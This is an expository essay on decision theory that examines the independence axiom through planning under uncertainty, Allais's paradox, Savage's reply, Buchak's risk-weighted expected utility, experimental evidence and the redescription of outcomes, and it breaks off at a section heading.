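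Suppose the traveller gets the laptop with probability q and otherwise goes to Ecuador, and she must again decide whether to book before the draw. Booking is worth 10 − 4q and not booking is worth 2 + 7q. As q rises from 0, the value of her best plan falls from 10 to about 7.1 at q = 8/11, where she stops booking, and then rises to 9 at q = 1. A 50% chance of each of her two favourite prizes, Ecuador and the laptop, is worth exactly as much to her as Iceland for certain, and if the chance of the laptop is 60%, she prefers Iceland.

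With an early draw, her value is 10 − q, a straight line from 10 to 9. Her loss from uncertainty is the gap between this line and her value with a late draw. It equals 3q until she stops booking and 8(1 − q) after that, so it peaks at about 2.2 when q = 8/11. kilobug is therefore right that the loss isn't proportional to the uncertainty. His claim that certainty has a special status is weaker. benelliott, a reader, replied that information does not suddenly appear when a person becomes certain. In the example, the traveller loses 0.03 when the chance of the laptop is 1%, with no extra loss for moving away from certainty.

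### Where independence still holds

The traveller obeys the axiom if we apply it to pairs of a prize and a preparation. With leave booked, Iceland is better than the laptop (8 against 6), and it remains better when each is mixed with a trip to Ecuador with leave booked (9 against 8). With no leave booked, the laptop is better than Iceland (9 against 2), and it remains better when each is mixed with Ecuador without leave (5.5 against 2). Her preference seems to reverse only if we treat the laptop with leave booked and the laptop without it as the same outcome, when they are different outcomes.

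She also obeys the axiom over prizes alone when the coin that mixes the gambles lands before the deadline. The value of the mixture is then the average of the values of its parts, so a common prize adds the same amount to both sides. Only a coin that lands after the deadline can reverse her preference. The two coins are equivalent under the reduction of compound lotteries, because they give the same chances of the same prizes, but they are not equivalent for someone who has to prepare.

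Chew and Epstein (1989), in *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution of Uncertainty*, prove a general connection of this kind. Suppose that an agent's preferences today agree with the preferences she will have tomorrow, and that she doesn't care when she learns a result. Given a technical assumption of continuity, tomorrow's preferences must then follow expected utility theory. To allow preferences that violate the theory, we have to give up one of the first two assumptions. In the traveller's case we give up the second, since she has an excellent reason to care when the draw takes place.

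### Planning and anxiety

Economists knew about this effect long before kilobug's post. Spence and Zeckhauser's three-page note *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions* (1972) is about people who must decide how much to spend before they know a lottery's outcome. Bordley (1988) writes in *The Cost of Delayed Lottery Resolution* that the earlier work had established that a lottery's utility does not equal its expected utility if someone has to make consumption decisions while she waits for the result.

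In this literature the prizes are usually incomes and the preparation is saving or borrowing. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, describe an employee who may get a promotion and a large pay rise in several years. If she learns now that she will get it, she can spend more at once. If she has to wait for the news, she can spend more now only by risking debts she can't afford.

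People can want early news for reasons other than planning. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, model a person who cares when uncertainty resolves even if she can do nothing with the information. No single utility function over her payoffs can represent her preferences. Chew and Epstein give the example of a doctoral student whose examiners have just graded his papers and who is about to leave for a month in France that he has already paid for. He may prefer to learn his result before he goes or after he gets back, and Chew and Epstein regard both preferences as rational.

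An agent of this kind can satisfy independence where the traveller violates it, so a preference for early news is not enough to produce kilobug's reversal. In the Kreps and Porteus model, she ranks lotteries that resolve on the same date by their expected utility. A separate function converts this expected utility into a value today, and she prefers early news if the function is convex and late news if it is concave. So if she preferred the laptop to Iceland, she would still prefer it when each was mixed with Ecuador, provided all the draws happened on the same date.

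Kreps and Porteus (1979), in *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern and Induced Preferences*, connected the two motives by interpreting the preferences in their model as the result of a preparatory action. Machina (1984), in *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences*, considered a slightly more general class. Ergin and Sarver explain that in Kreps and Porteus's interpretation the action affects how much is at stake but never which lottery is better, while Machina's version drops that restriction. The traveller example requires Machina's version, because Iceland is better than the laptop if the traveller books leave and worse if not. Kraus and Sagi (1999), in *Inter-Temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, still describe non-linear induced preferences as a problem raised by the 1979 paper, and propose to accommodate them with a theory of changing tastes.

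We can often tell a planner from an anxious person by offering prizes that are equally good. Chew and Epstein change their example so that the student has finished his degree and knows that one of two universities has offered him a job, but not which. He likes both jobs equally, and Chew and Epstein find it plausible that fewer people would mind waiting in this case. But suppose he has to rent a flat in one of the cities before he leaves, and either job is worth 10 to him with a flat in the right city and 4 with a flat in the wrong one. If he rents without knowing which job he has, an even chance of the two is worth only 7, so he will want to know at once, even though neither answer is better news.

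Later work separates two motives for wanting early news. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) distinguish a purely psychological preference for early news about consumption from the value of early news about income for planning. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017), who measured in the laboratory how much people value early news, point out that the planning motive arises even under standard preferences.

An observer who sees only which lotteries a person chooses may be unable to tell the motives apart. Ergin and Sarver prove that, under their axioms, we can model anyone who prefers early news as taking a hidden action between the two stages at which news arrives. The action might be renting a house near a child's future school or preparing mentally. A parent who seems to violate independence when we record only the schools may satisfy it once we also record the houses.

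### The forum dispute

Several readers made this point against kilobug's post. Nisan replied that an outcome is a whole history of the world, including the waiting period and what the person does during it. benelliott listed six outcomes, one for each prize with and without preparation, which are the six cells of the traveller's first table. If Iceland with preparation is better than a laptop after wasted preparation, the axiom implies that a well-prepared person should choose the lottery between the two trips, which is the choice kilobug offered as a counterexample. gwern added that preparing for a trip that may not happen is an ordinary gamble, which a person can evaluate by weighing the cost against the chance of using the preparation.

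Another reader admitted making the same mistake. He had argued that a rational agent might prefer Ecuador to Iceland but choose Iceland because spies were watching. Someone pointed out that the agent's actual options were a trip to Ecuador that spies know about and a trip to Iceland that spies know about.

kilobug was not persuaded. He answered that if his critics had to split up the options before the axiom would fit, they had shown that it doesn't fit the options people are offered. This would be a good objection if benelliott had invented a distinction to rescue the axiom. But whether the traveller has booked leave is a plain fact about her life, and she cares about it whatever she thinks of decision theory. benelliott compared the argument to a refutation of transitivity by three tennis players, each of whom beats one of the others and loses to the third. The axiom of transitivity concerns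 preferences, and nobody claimed that it held for tennis results.

kilobug's complaint about the labour involved is more serious. He had mentioned only a few preparations, such as booking leave, applying for a passport, and buying a laptop himself once he knows that he won't be given one. Each yes-or-no preparation doubles the number of outcomes, so three prizes and ten preparations give 3,072 of them. He argued that a theory which can't handle a choice until someone has converted it into a much larger one should include instructions for the conversion. gwern replied that most optimisation problems are hard to compute and that this doesn't make the axioms false. Both are right. The axiom is consistent with everything kilobug says about planning, but a person who applies it to prizes as we normally describe them can go wrong, and nothing in the axiom will warn her.

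He also argued that the conversion has no natural end. If an outcome includes everything, it includes the memory of what else might have happened. An apple won in a lottery that could have given the winner cholera is then "an apple, after nearly getting cholera", a different outcome from an apple chosen from a bowl. If no outcome ever appears in two different choices, the axiom has nothing to apply to. benelliott conceded that pure logic and the independence axiom almost never yield a useful conclusion by themselves. We also have to assume that some differences are too small to matter, as we do when we treat the edge of a desk as a straight line. As a rule of thumb, he suggested that if there is a long gap between the choice and the draw, the description should include the decisions a person makes in the meantime. Once she knows the result, we can usually ignore what else might have happened.

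kilobug largely accepted this, but asked how anyone could measure the error in such an approximation. For preparations, the formula for V(L) provides an answer. The error in a lottery's value is the difference between what it is worth with an early draw and with a late one. If the same preparation is best whatever the result, the error is zero and we can leave that preparation out, which cuts down the 3,072 outcomes considerably. If the error is small compared with the difference between the options, we can rank the options by their prizes alone. For the traveller it is 1.5 in the laptop lottery, while with an early draw the two lotteries differ by only 0.5, so for her the approximation fails.

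The axiom still rules out some preferences once we include the preparations. It implies that induced preferences are convex, so a person who cares only about prizes and preparations will never pay to postpone the news or value a mixture above the better of its two parts. Some people prefer to wait because they want to keep hoping. Faria defends the Kreps and Porteus model as a way to represent such people, and shows that they can still carry out their plans consistently if they give up a reduction axiom. kilobug's argument can't explain their preference, since it gives them a reason to want the news sooner.

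### When the choice can wait

How much of this applies to a decision depends on what the person can leave until later. In *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing in networks*, Cominetti and Torrico (2013) illustrate the independence axiom with a driver who prefers road X to road Y for the last part of her journey. To reach either road she must cross a bridge, which may be closed. If it is, she must take a long detour, Z. The axiom requires her to prefer the plan "X if the bridge is open, otherwise Z" to the same plan with Y in place of X.

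Suppose X always takes 50 minutes, Y takes 35 minutes with probability 0.8 and 100 minutes otherwise, and Z takes 100 minutes. The bridge is open one time in four. If we multiply out the probabilities, the choice looks like this:

| Plan | Journey times |
|---|---|
| X if the bridge is open | 50 minutes with probability 0.25, 100 minutes with probability 0.75 |
| Y if the bridge is open | 35 minutes with probability 0.2, 100 minutes with probability 0.8 |

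Cominetti and Torrico report that most people prefer X to Y when the bridge isn't in question, but tend to choose the second of these lotteries. They point out that the lotteries don't show that the driver can choose her road after she finds out whether the bridge is open. If it is open, she faces the same choice between X and Y as she does when the bridge isn't in question. If it is closed, her preference between them makes no difference. They suggest that the inconsistency might disappear if people saw the choice in this form, though they say someone would have to check this against what drivers do.

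The driver has nothing to prepare, so kilobug's argument gives her no reason to switch to Y. It would give her a reason if X were a toll road and she had to buy a pass before setting out. Like the grandchild with the passport, she would then be paying in full for something she would probably not use.

kilobug also applies his argument to the choices that Allais made famous, on the grounds that a person who is certain of a large sum can plan around it. With a delay before the draw, this can work. Take Gustafsson's gambler, who prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but switches when both chances are cut by a third. Suppose she has to decide before the draw whether to resign from her job and take up a place on a course, and that her utilities are these:

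| Prize | She resigns | She keeps her job |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 14 | 13 |
| $1 million | 10 | 6 |
| Nothing | −10 | 0 |

If she is sure of the $1 million, she resigns, and the money is worth 10 to her. In the other three lotteries she does better to keep her job. The one-in-two chance of $3 million is worth 6.5, the one-in-three chance is worth 4.33, and the two-in-three chance of $1 million is worth 4. So she has the preferences that seemed to violate independence, even though she maximises expected utility throughout. If she could wait for the result before deciding whether to resign, the two-in-three chance of $1 million would be worth 6.67 and the one-in-three chance of $3 million only 4.67, and she would prefer the $1 million in both pairs.

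A reader objected that in the usual version of the problem the certainty lasts for a few seconds, which leaves nothing to decide. kilobug replied that neither the problem nor the axiom specifies timing, so people may reasonably allow for some delay. Allowing for a delay may explain why the sure million appeals to many of them. But people who still have both preferences after being told that the draw is immediate can't defend them by citing plans they had to make while waiting.

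## The view that the worth of one branch depends on the others

Some people keep both of Allais's preferences even when the draw is immediate and they have nothing to prepare. They have the strongest case against the independence axiom, because it does not depend on fees, deadlines or anything else that a fuller model would include. They think an agent should judge a gamble as a whole, and that what she might win in one branch can rightly affect how much she cares about another.

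### The four gambles

Allais devised his choices in 1952, the year he and a few French colleagues argued against the mostly American supporters of expected utility theory at a conference in Paris. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, reconstructs the debate and finds that it was mainly about how a rational person should choose, not how real people do. Allais used prizes of 100 million and 500 million French francs, which later writers usually change to 1 million and 5 million dollars or euros.

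The agent first chooses between these two gambles:

- Gamble 1: $1 million for certain.
- Gamble 2: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million, and a 1% chance of nothing.

Then she chooses between these:

- Gamble 3: an 11% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing.
- Gamble 4: a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. Gamble 2 pays $1.39 million on average, so they give up an average of $390,000 by refusing it. A risk-averse expected-utility maximiser might also refuse it, but the combination of the two choices conflicts with expected utility theory.

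Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If the agent maximises expected utility and prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, then

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

If she also prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, then

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

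0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The second and fourth lines contradict each other whatever the three utilities are, so the contradiction remains even if money matters less to people the more they have.

This shows that the agent violates the theory, but not which axiom she violates. To connect the choices with independence, Mongin introduces a lottery, L, which pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Gamble 2 is then an 11% chance of L and an 89% chance of $1 million, and Gamble 4 is an 11% chance of L and an 89% chance of nothing. Gambles 1 and 3 are the same mixtures with $1 million in place of L. Gambles 1 and 2 therefore have the same remaining 89%, as do Gambles 3 and 4, so independence requires the agent to rank each pair as she ranks $1 million and L.

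This step also relies on the reduction axiom, because L is a lottery inside a lottery. The agent might therefore be violating reduction rather than independence. Mongin reports that most theorists still attribute the violation to independence, partly because alternative theories that keep reduction are mathematically easier to build.

### Savage's tickets

Savage was at the conference to present the theory he published in 1954. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) describes how Allais showed him the two choices during a lunch break. Savage picked Gambles 1 and 4, violating his own axioms.

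In his book, he admitted this and explained why the choices are attractive. When people compare Gambles 1 and 2, the chance of a very large fortune doesn't seem worth even a small risk of losing a large one. When they compare Gambles 3 and 4, the chances of winning look almost the same, so they choose the bigger prize.

Savage then imagined a lottery with 100 numbered tickets that would produce the same four gambles. His prizes were half as large as the ones here.

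| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

If the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, Gambles 1 and 2 have the same outcome, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. On the first eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Savage therefore asked himself whether he would trade a guaranteed prize for ten chances in eleven of a prize five times as large. He would not, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He was still drawn to his original answer, but he concluded that "I have corrected an error". He compared himself to a man who adds a radio to the car he is buying because its price seems small compared with the car's, then realises that he would never pay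 that much for a radio if he already had the car.

Savage could also have made his preferences consistent by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. As Dietrich and colleagues emphasise, a person who discovers an inconsistency in her preferences doesn't learn from it which of them to give up. Savage decided by considering the eleven tickets on their own. Dietrich and colleagues argue that this is a legitimate way to reason towards satisfying an axiom, because he did not start from the premise that rationality required him to satisfy it.

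But the table is less neutral than it looks. Allais specified only probabilities, and Dietrich and colleagues note that there is no unique way to translate his gambles into states of the world. We could let Gamble 4 win on tickets 12 to 21 instead. Its chances would be the same, but Gambles 3 and 4 would then share only the blanks on tickets 22 to 100, and the pair would no longer match Gambles 1 and 2. An agent who cares only about prizes and their probabilities must treat both layouts alike, so Savage can fairly ask her to consider his layout. She can reply that it is persuasive because it makes the last column easy to ignore, and she thinks that column matters.

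Allais thought the axiom was popular because of such presentations. In a passage quoted in *A Million for Sure*, he wrote that people accept the axiom without much thought because "they do not realize all the implications".

### Risk-weighted expected utility

If the worth of one branch depends on the others, we need to know how much. One reader of *On The Independence Axiom* complained that the essay defends Allais's preferences at length without giving anything like an algorithm for taking the rest of a gamble into account. The philosopher Lara Buchak provides one in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Economists had used similar formulas since the 1980s to describe how people choose, but Buchak defends hers as an account of how a rational agent may choose.

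To apply her rule, we list a gamble's outcomes from worst to best. The agent is certain to get at least the worst outcome, x₁, so we start with its utility. We then add each improvement in utility, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

Here p₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better, p₃ the probability of x₃ or better, and so on. The risk function r never falls as the probability rises, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives little weight to improvements she is unlikely to get.

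Suppose that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and that r(p) = p². In Gamble 2, the agent has a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, so it is worth

0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.

The four gambles compare as follows:

| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
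| 4 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities takes Gambles 2 and 4. Buchak's agent takes Gambles 1 and 4, as Savage did at lunch.

Savage's tickets show where the difference comes from. If the agent takes Gamble 2 instead of Gamble 1, she gains 0.01 in value on tickets 2 to 11 and loses 0.0199 on ticket 1. The loss is 0.0199 because her chance of at least $1 million falls from 100% to 99%, and 1² − 0.99² = 0.0199. If she takes Gamble 4 instead of Gamble 3, she gains the same 0.01 on tickets 2 to 11 but loses only 0.0021 on ticket 1, because her chance of at least $1 million falls from 11% to 10%. A million dollars on ticket 1 is worth over nine times as much to her when every other ticket wins as when only ten others do, whereas for an expected-utility maximiser it is worth 0.01 in both cases.

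An agent who squares probabilities values a gamble at the average utility of the worse of two independent draws from it. If one draw has probability p of reaching a given level of utility, the worse of two reaches it only if both do, which has probability p². The agent judges the chances correctly and knows that there will be only one draw, but she gives more weight to bad outcomes.

### Why the spread might matter

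Utilities represent how much an agent wants each outcome, and probabilities represent how likely it is. Buchak argues that the agent must also decide how far a chance of doing very well makes up for a chance of doing badly. Two gambles can have the same average utility even though one has a much worse minimum or a much wider spread. Expected utility theory requires the agent to be indifferent between them, but Buchak thinks a rational agent may care about such features of the whole gamble, just as she may care more about some outcomes than others.

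Suppose an agent can have 1 for certain or an even chance of 2 or 0, where the numbers already measure utility. Both options have an average of 1. If her risk function is r(p) = p², the gamble is worth only 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to her. Economists usually attribute caution to the declining value of extra money, but as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, someone could value every penny equally and still want to avoid gambles. Buchak's formula represents the declining value of money with the utility function u and the desire to avoid gambles with the risk function r.

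A reader of *On The Independence Axiom* mentions Buchak's comparison with the ethics of distribution. People who care about equality can reject a society with a higher total of wellbeing if it leaves some members very badly off. In the same way, an agent might treat her possible future selves as a population, and refuse a small gain for most of them if it means disaster for a few. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because all the members of a society exist together, while only one of the agent's possible futures will happen. A defender of independence can say that nobody in a successful future has a claim that competes with the claims of anyone in a failed one. Buchak can answer that the agent has to choose before she knows which future will be hers, and that taking an average is itself a way of trading them off. Neither argument seems to give the other side a reason it must accept.

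The usual argument for averages is that, over many independent gambles of moderate size, an agent who always chooses the higher expected utility is very likely to end up with the higher total. Buchak's agent can agree with most of this. Suppose she faces a hundred independent gambles, each with an even chance of 2 and 0, and judges them as a single gamble on their total. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out, so with r(p) = p² the whole series is worth about 94 to her, or 0.94 per gamble, compared with 0.5 for one gamble judged alone. The dispute is therefore mainly about large decisions that she will face only once or a few times, such as an offer of $1 million.

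Her rule still satisfies a restricted version of independence, which applies when swapping the common prize leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged. In Allais's choices, the swap changes the order. The common prize on tickets 12 to 100 ranks between the other outcomes of Gamble 2 when it is $1 million, but ties with the worst one when it is nothing.

### What people choose

Later in 1952, Allais sent out a questionnaire and gave a shorter version to a seminar in Paris. He selected 101 sets of answers for analysis but published no results until 1979, when he reported that 46% violated expected utility theory on these choices. Mongin points out that Allais did not select his respondents by any rigorous principle, that the two groups did not answer exactly the same questions, and that the questionnaire was mainly designed to estimate people's utility functions.

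Mongin reviews five proper experiments that came later, from 1968 to 1979, each with 19 to 72 participants, nearly all of them students. The share of violations ranged from 27% to 61%, and most results were below 43%. The highest figure comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979), who used smaller prizes that were close together. In their first question, 82% of participants preferred 2,400 in Israeli currency for certain to a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. They reported that 61% made both choices, although the overlap should be at least 65% if the same people answered both questions.

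Most violations go in the direction that Allais predicted. If people were choosing at random between options they found equally good, we would expect just as many to violate the axiom in the opposite direction, by choosing Gambles 2 and 3. MacCrimmon and Larsson (1979) also found violations when none of the options was certain, so a special liking for certainty can't be the whole explanation.

In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reviewed the published experiments and called the effect fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one, as in Kahneman and Tversky's question. In some other designs it tends to reverse.

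Carelessness can also produce a lopsided pattern of violations. Gustafsson's gambler, who shows a related effect, prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million but switches when both chances are cut by a third. Suppose a group of people all obey expected utility theory and slightly prefer the $1 million, but sometimes choose the other option by mistake. Cutting the chances brings the options closer in value, so they make more mistakes. If they choose the $1 million 80% of the time in the first pair and 60% in the second, 32% will switch from the safer option to the riskier one and only 12% will switch the other way. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that many of them reject independence.

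McGranaghan and co-authors (2024) tried to avoid this problem by asking people to value gambles instead of choosing between them, so that random errors would tend to cancel out. They found no systematic preference of the gambler's kind, although the same participants showed the usual effect when they made choices. This result doesn't necessarily apply to Allais's four gambles. For an expected-utility maximiser, Gambles 1 and 2 differ in value by the same amount as Gambles 3 and 4, so the size of the difference can't explain why people would make errors more often in one pair.

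People also violate independence in ways that Allais did not predict. Honda and Sun (2024), in *Non-Allais Paradox and Context-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, imagine someone who has a 90% chance of nothing. For the other 10%, she can choose $150 for certain or an even chance of $100 and $200, and she takes the gamble. But if she has a 90% chance of $90 instead of nothing, she prefers the $150. Honda and Sun found in an experiment that people reverse their preferences when the worst prize changes like this. Buchak's rule can't explain such a reversal, because the common prize is the worst outcome before and after the change, so it adds the same amount to the value of both options.

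Honda and Sun's survey of recent work cites further evidence against the idea that people follow a rule like Buchak's. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) found that the weight people give to an outcome hardly depends on where it ranks among the others. Jain and Nielsen (2024) found that many violations of independence involve a shift away from certainty, not towards it. In an experiment by Dembo and co-authors (2025), most participants departed from expected utility theory mainly for reasons other than failures of independence. Their choices could not be put in a consistent order, or they passed over an option that gave them a better chance of reaching any given level of payoff.

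### Whether the violators are mistaken

Nobody concludes from this last finding that a rational agent may pass over an option that is better at every level. By the same standard, counting the people who violate independence can't establish that it is too strong. *On The Independence Axiom* distinguishes the claim that people violate the axiom from the claim that it is too strong, but it also cites the many theories that relax independence as evidence for the second claim. One reader objected that some of the best known of these theories, such as prospect theory, were meant to describe how people behave, not how they should.

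Dietrich and colleagues quote Kahneman and Tversky as calling departures from expected utility theory "normatively unacceptable" and as expecting people to correct such departures once they notice them. The economist Itzhak Gilboa turns this expectation into a test, under which a way of behaving is irrational for someone if she would want to change it after seeing it analysed. Savage's first answer was irrational by this test, since he changed it after analysing it.

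Experiments on other people have given mixed results. Slovic and Tversky (1974) presented arguments for and against the axiom to participants who had faced Allais's choices, and few of those who had violated it were persuaded to accept it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, had them choose between lotteries, and then pointed out any conflicts. Many participants wanted to satisfy the standard axioms and changed their choices to do so.

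These revisions are better evidence than the original choices, because they show what people endorse once they see the conflict. But Buchak claims only that a rational agent may have Allais's preferences, which can be true even if many people decide that they don't want them. To refute her, a defender of the axiom would have to show that people who understand the conflict and keep their preferences are making a mistake.

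Allais would have put the question to a more select group. Mongin argues that Allais cared less about whether particular choices are rational than about whether the person making them is, and that he hoped to define rationality by experiment. On Mongin's reading, we should first use people's considered judgements to identify participants who are rational on other grounds, and then see which rules they follow. This gives some authority to thoughtful people who violate the axiom, but also to Savage, who was as well qualified as anyone and changed his mind.

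### The safety net in another branch

*On The Independence Axiom* argues that a large common prize should make an agent bolder. In a reply to a reader, its author imagines an agent who has a 90% chance of some prize C and must choose now what she gets if she doesn't win it. She can take a sure gain of $5,000 or an even chance of doubling or halving her wealth. The author thinks she can take the gamble if C is $1 million, but that the $5,000 becomes much more valuable if C is nothing. C has the same probability under both options, so reversing her choice in this way would violate independence.

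The reader replied that there is "a hole in the net". If the agent takes the risky option, she has a 5% chance of halving her wealth, and in that event she doesn't have the $1 million either.

Another reader thought the argument was "exactly backwards" as a defence of Allais's preferences. When the common prize on tickets 12 to 100 is $1 million, people choose the safer Gamble 1. When it is nothing, they choose the riskier Gamble 4. They therefore take less risk when the safety net is larger, while the argument implies that they should take more. The essay also suggests that people don't want to lose the floor that the certain $1 million gives them. That explanation fits their choices much better, but it implies that a large safety net can make people more cautious.

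We can test the safety-net argument with Buchak's rule. Let the safe option have a utility of 1, the risky option an even chance of 3 or 0, and C a utility of either 0 or 10. The table compares the risk functions r(p) = p² and r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p).

| Value of C | With r(p) = p² | With r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe option (0.0100 against 0.0075) | Risky option (0.076 against 0.051) |
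| 10 | Risky option (8.38 against 8.29) | Safe option (7.15 against 7.12) |

An agent who uses the squaring function behaves as the essay recommends, and an agent who uses the other function does the opposite. Yet both choose Gambles 1 and 4 in Allais's choices with utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Someone can therefore accept Allais's preferences, and even Buchak's whole theory, without accepting that a large prize elsewhere is a reason to take more risk.

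The two agents differ because the value of C determines which probabilities the choice can affect. When C is the best outcome, the choice affects the agent's chances of getting at least a given amount only in the range from 90% to 100%. When C is the worst, it affects them only in the range from 0% to 10%. She is more cautious in whichever range her risk function bends more sharply relative to its slope. This is the lower range for the squaring function and the upper range for the other function.

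The objection that the argument is backwards shows that Allais's choices are poor evidence for the essay's claim, but not that a larger common prize always makes people more careful. In Allais's choices, the common prize of $1 million is large, but it also equals the safe prize, so taking the safe option removes all uncertainty. If we raise the common prize to $10 million, with a utility of 3, the squaring function gives the previously safe option a value of 2.58 and the risky one 2.75. The agent therefore gambles, as she does when the common prize is nothing, although she plays safe when it is $1 million.

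The essay takes its own rule from ergodicity economics, a research programme that evaluates gambles by how fast wealth grows over time. Under this rule, an agent should use a logarithmic function if her gains and losses multiply her wealth, and count every dollar equally if they add to it. The author claims that a change in C can therefore change which function she should apply to the whole package. Several readers doubted that this violates independence. One pointed out that an agent with a fixed logarithmic utility function, who obeys the axiom, would make the same choices when wealth multiplies. The author replied that the rule and the fixed function lead to different choices when gains only add up. Even if he is right, the rule would make an agent's preferences depend on the process by which C affects her wealth, not on whether C is large enough to serve as a safety net.

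A critic of independence can still recommend more risk when C is large, but she has to defend a risk function with the right shape.

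## Whether having had a chance is part of the outcome

Defenders of the independence axiom have a standard reply to anyone who thinks the other branches of a gamble matter. If the agent cares about what might have happened, they say, the description of the outcome should include it. "She lost after a good chance of winning" can then be a different outcome from "she lost and never had a chance", and preferences that seemed to violate the axiom may turn out to satisfy it. The traveller's outcomes had to include whether she had booked leave, which is a plain fact about her life. It is much less clear that an unrealised chance is a fact of the same kind.

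### One car and two children

A parent has one old car and two children who both want it. She thinks it would be equally good for either child to have the car, but she would rather toss a coin than just give it to one of them. The economist Peter Diamond used a case with this structure in 1967, and Mark Machina later retold it with a mother who has one treat to give away.

Write O for "the older child gets the car" and Y for "the younger child gets the car", and let ~ mean "exactly as good as". The parent thinks that Y ~ O. If we mix each side at even odds with O, independence implies that

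½Y + ½O ~ ½O + ½O.

The left side is the coin toss and the right side is O for certain. She should therefore find the toss exactly as good as giving the car to the older child, but she prefers the toss.

No utility function over O and Y can represent this preference, because if both are worth 10, their average is also 10. Buchak's rule can't represent it either, because her risk function changes the weight of an improvement over the worst outcome, and here neither outcome is better than the other. The parent also differs from the traveller, since someone who only needs to prepare never values a mixture above the better of its parts.

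In a 2012 forum post, *Why you must maximize expected utility*, Benja Fallenstein replies that the parent cares about more than who gets the car. She may prefer that the younger child get it by a coin toss rather than by her decision, but then these are different outcomes. Suppose either result is worth 12 to her if a coin decides and 10 if she decides. The toss is then worth 12, and the derivation above fails because the toss is no longer a mixture of the two outcomes she could have chosen directly.

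Fallenstein adds a variation in which the parent could instead ask the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher which of them was better behaved, and the parent thinks either answer equally likely. This gives each child the same chance as the coin does. If the parent would still rather toss the coin, equal chances can't be all she wants. Fallenstein concludes that the parent should work out which feature of the world she does want and include it in the outcome. This works against a parent who prefers the coin, but one who is happy with either method can still maintain that equal chances are good in themselves.

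*On The Independence Axiom* describes a milder defence by another forum writer, Academian. On this view, indifference in the theory means only that the agent has no preference strong enough to justify accepting a lower probability of something important. The parent can then like the toss a little and still count as indifferent. The essay's objection, which seems right, is that this works only for preferences too weak to matter. The defence doesn't cover a parent who would accept a 1% risk of losing the car altogether in order to toss for it.

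### The charge of emptiness

People with Allais's preferences can give the same reply. Someone who refuses Gamble 2 may dread winning nothing after having a 99% chance of at least $1 million. With Gamble 4, she would have expected to win nothing. If "nothing, with bitter disappointment" counts as a separate outcome, Gambles 2 and 4 no longer give the same result on ticket 1, and her two choices don't violate the sure-thing principle.

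We can work out how bad the disappointment has to be. Let nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2, and let disappointment reduce her utility by d. Gamble 4 is better than Gamble 3, by 0.12 to 0.11. Gamble 2 has an expected utility of 1.01 − 0.01d, so she prefers the certain million only if d is more than 1, which means the disappointment must reduce her utility by more than the million adds to it. If $5 million has a utility of 2, d must be more than 9. Some people may feel disappointment this strongly, but that is a substantial claim about them and could easily be false.

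Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, complain that such accounts usually include only some of the agent's regrets. An agent who is prone to regret should also regret taking the certain million if one of tickets 2 to 11 comes up, since she would then have won $5 million. Whether she still ends up with Allais's preferences depends on the relative strength of these regrets.

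The more common complaint is that outcomes can be redescribed too easily. Baccelli and Mongin quote Howard Raiffa's 1968 remark that "no longer is zero the same as zero" and Amos Tversky's 1975 warning that, without constraints, we can always interpret the consequences so that they satisfy the axioms. We could then use the theory neither to predict what people do nor to advise them. *On The Independence Axiom* distinguishes two versions of the axiom. In the first, outcomes can include any feature of the context, so nothing could violate the axiom. In the second, outcomes are things like money and years of life, which gives the axiom content, but Allais's choices violate it. The essay attacks only the second version. Gustafsson, for one, defends the axiom for outcomes that include everything the agent cares about, so the essay doesn't undermine his position unless his version of the axiom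 really is empty.

### Rules for telling outcomes apart

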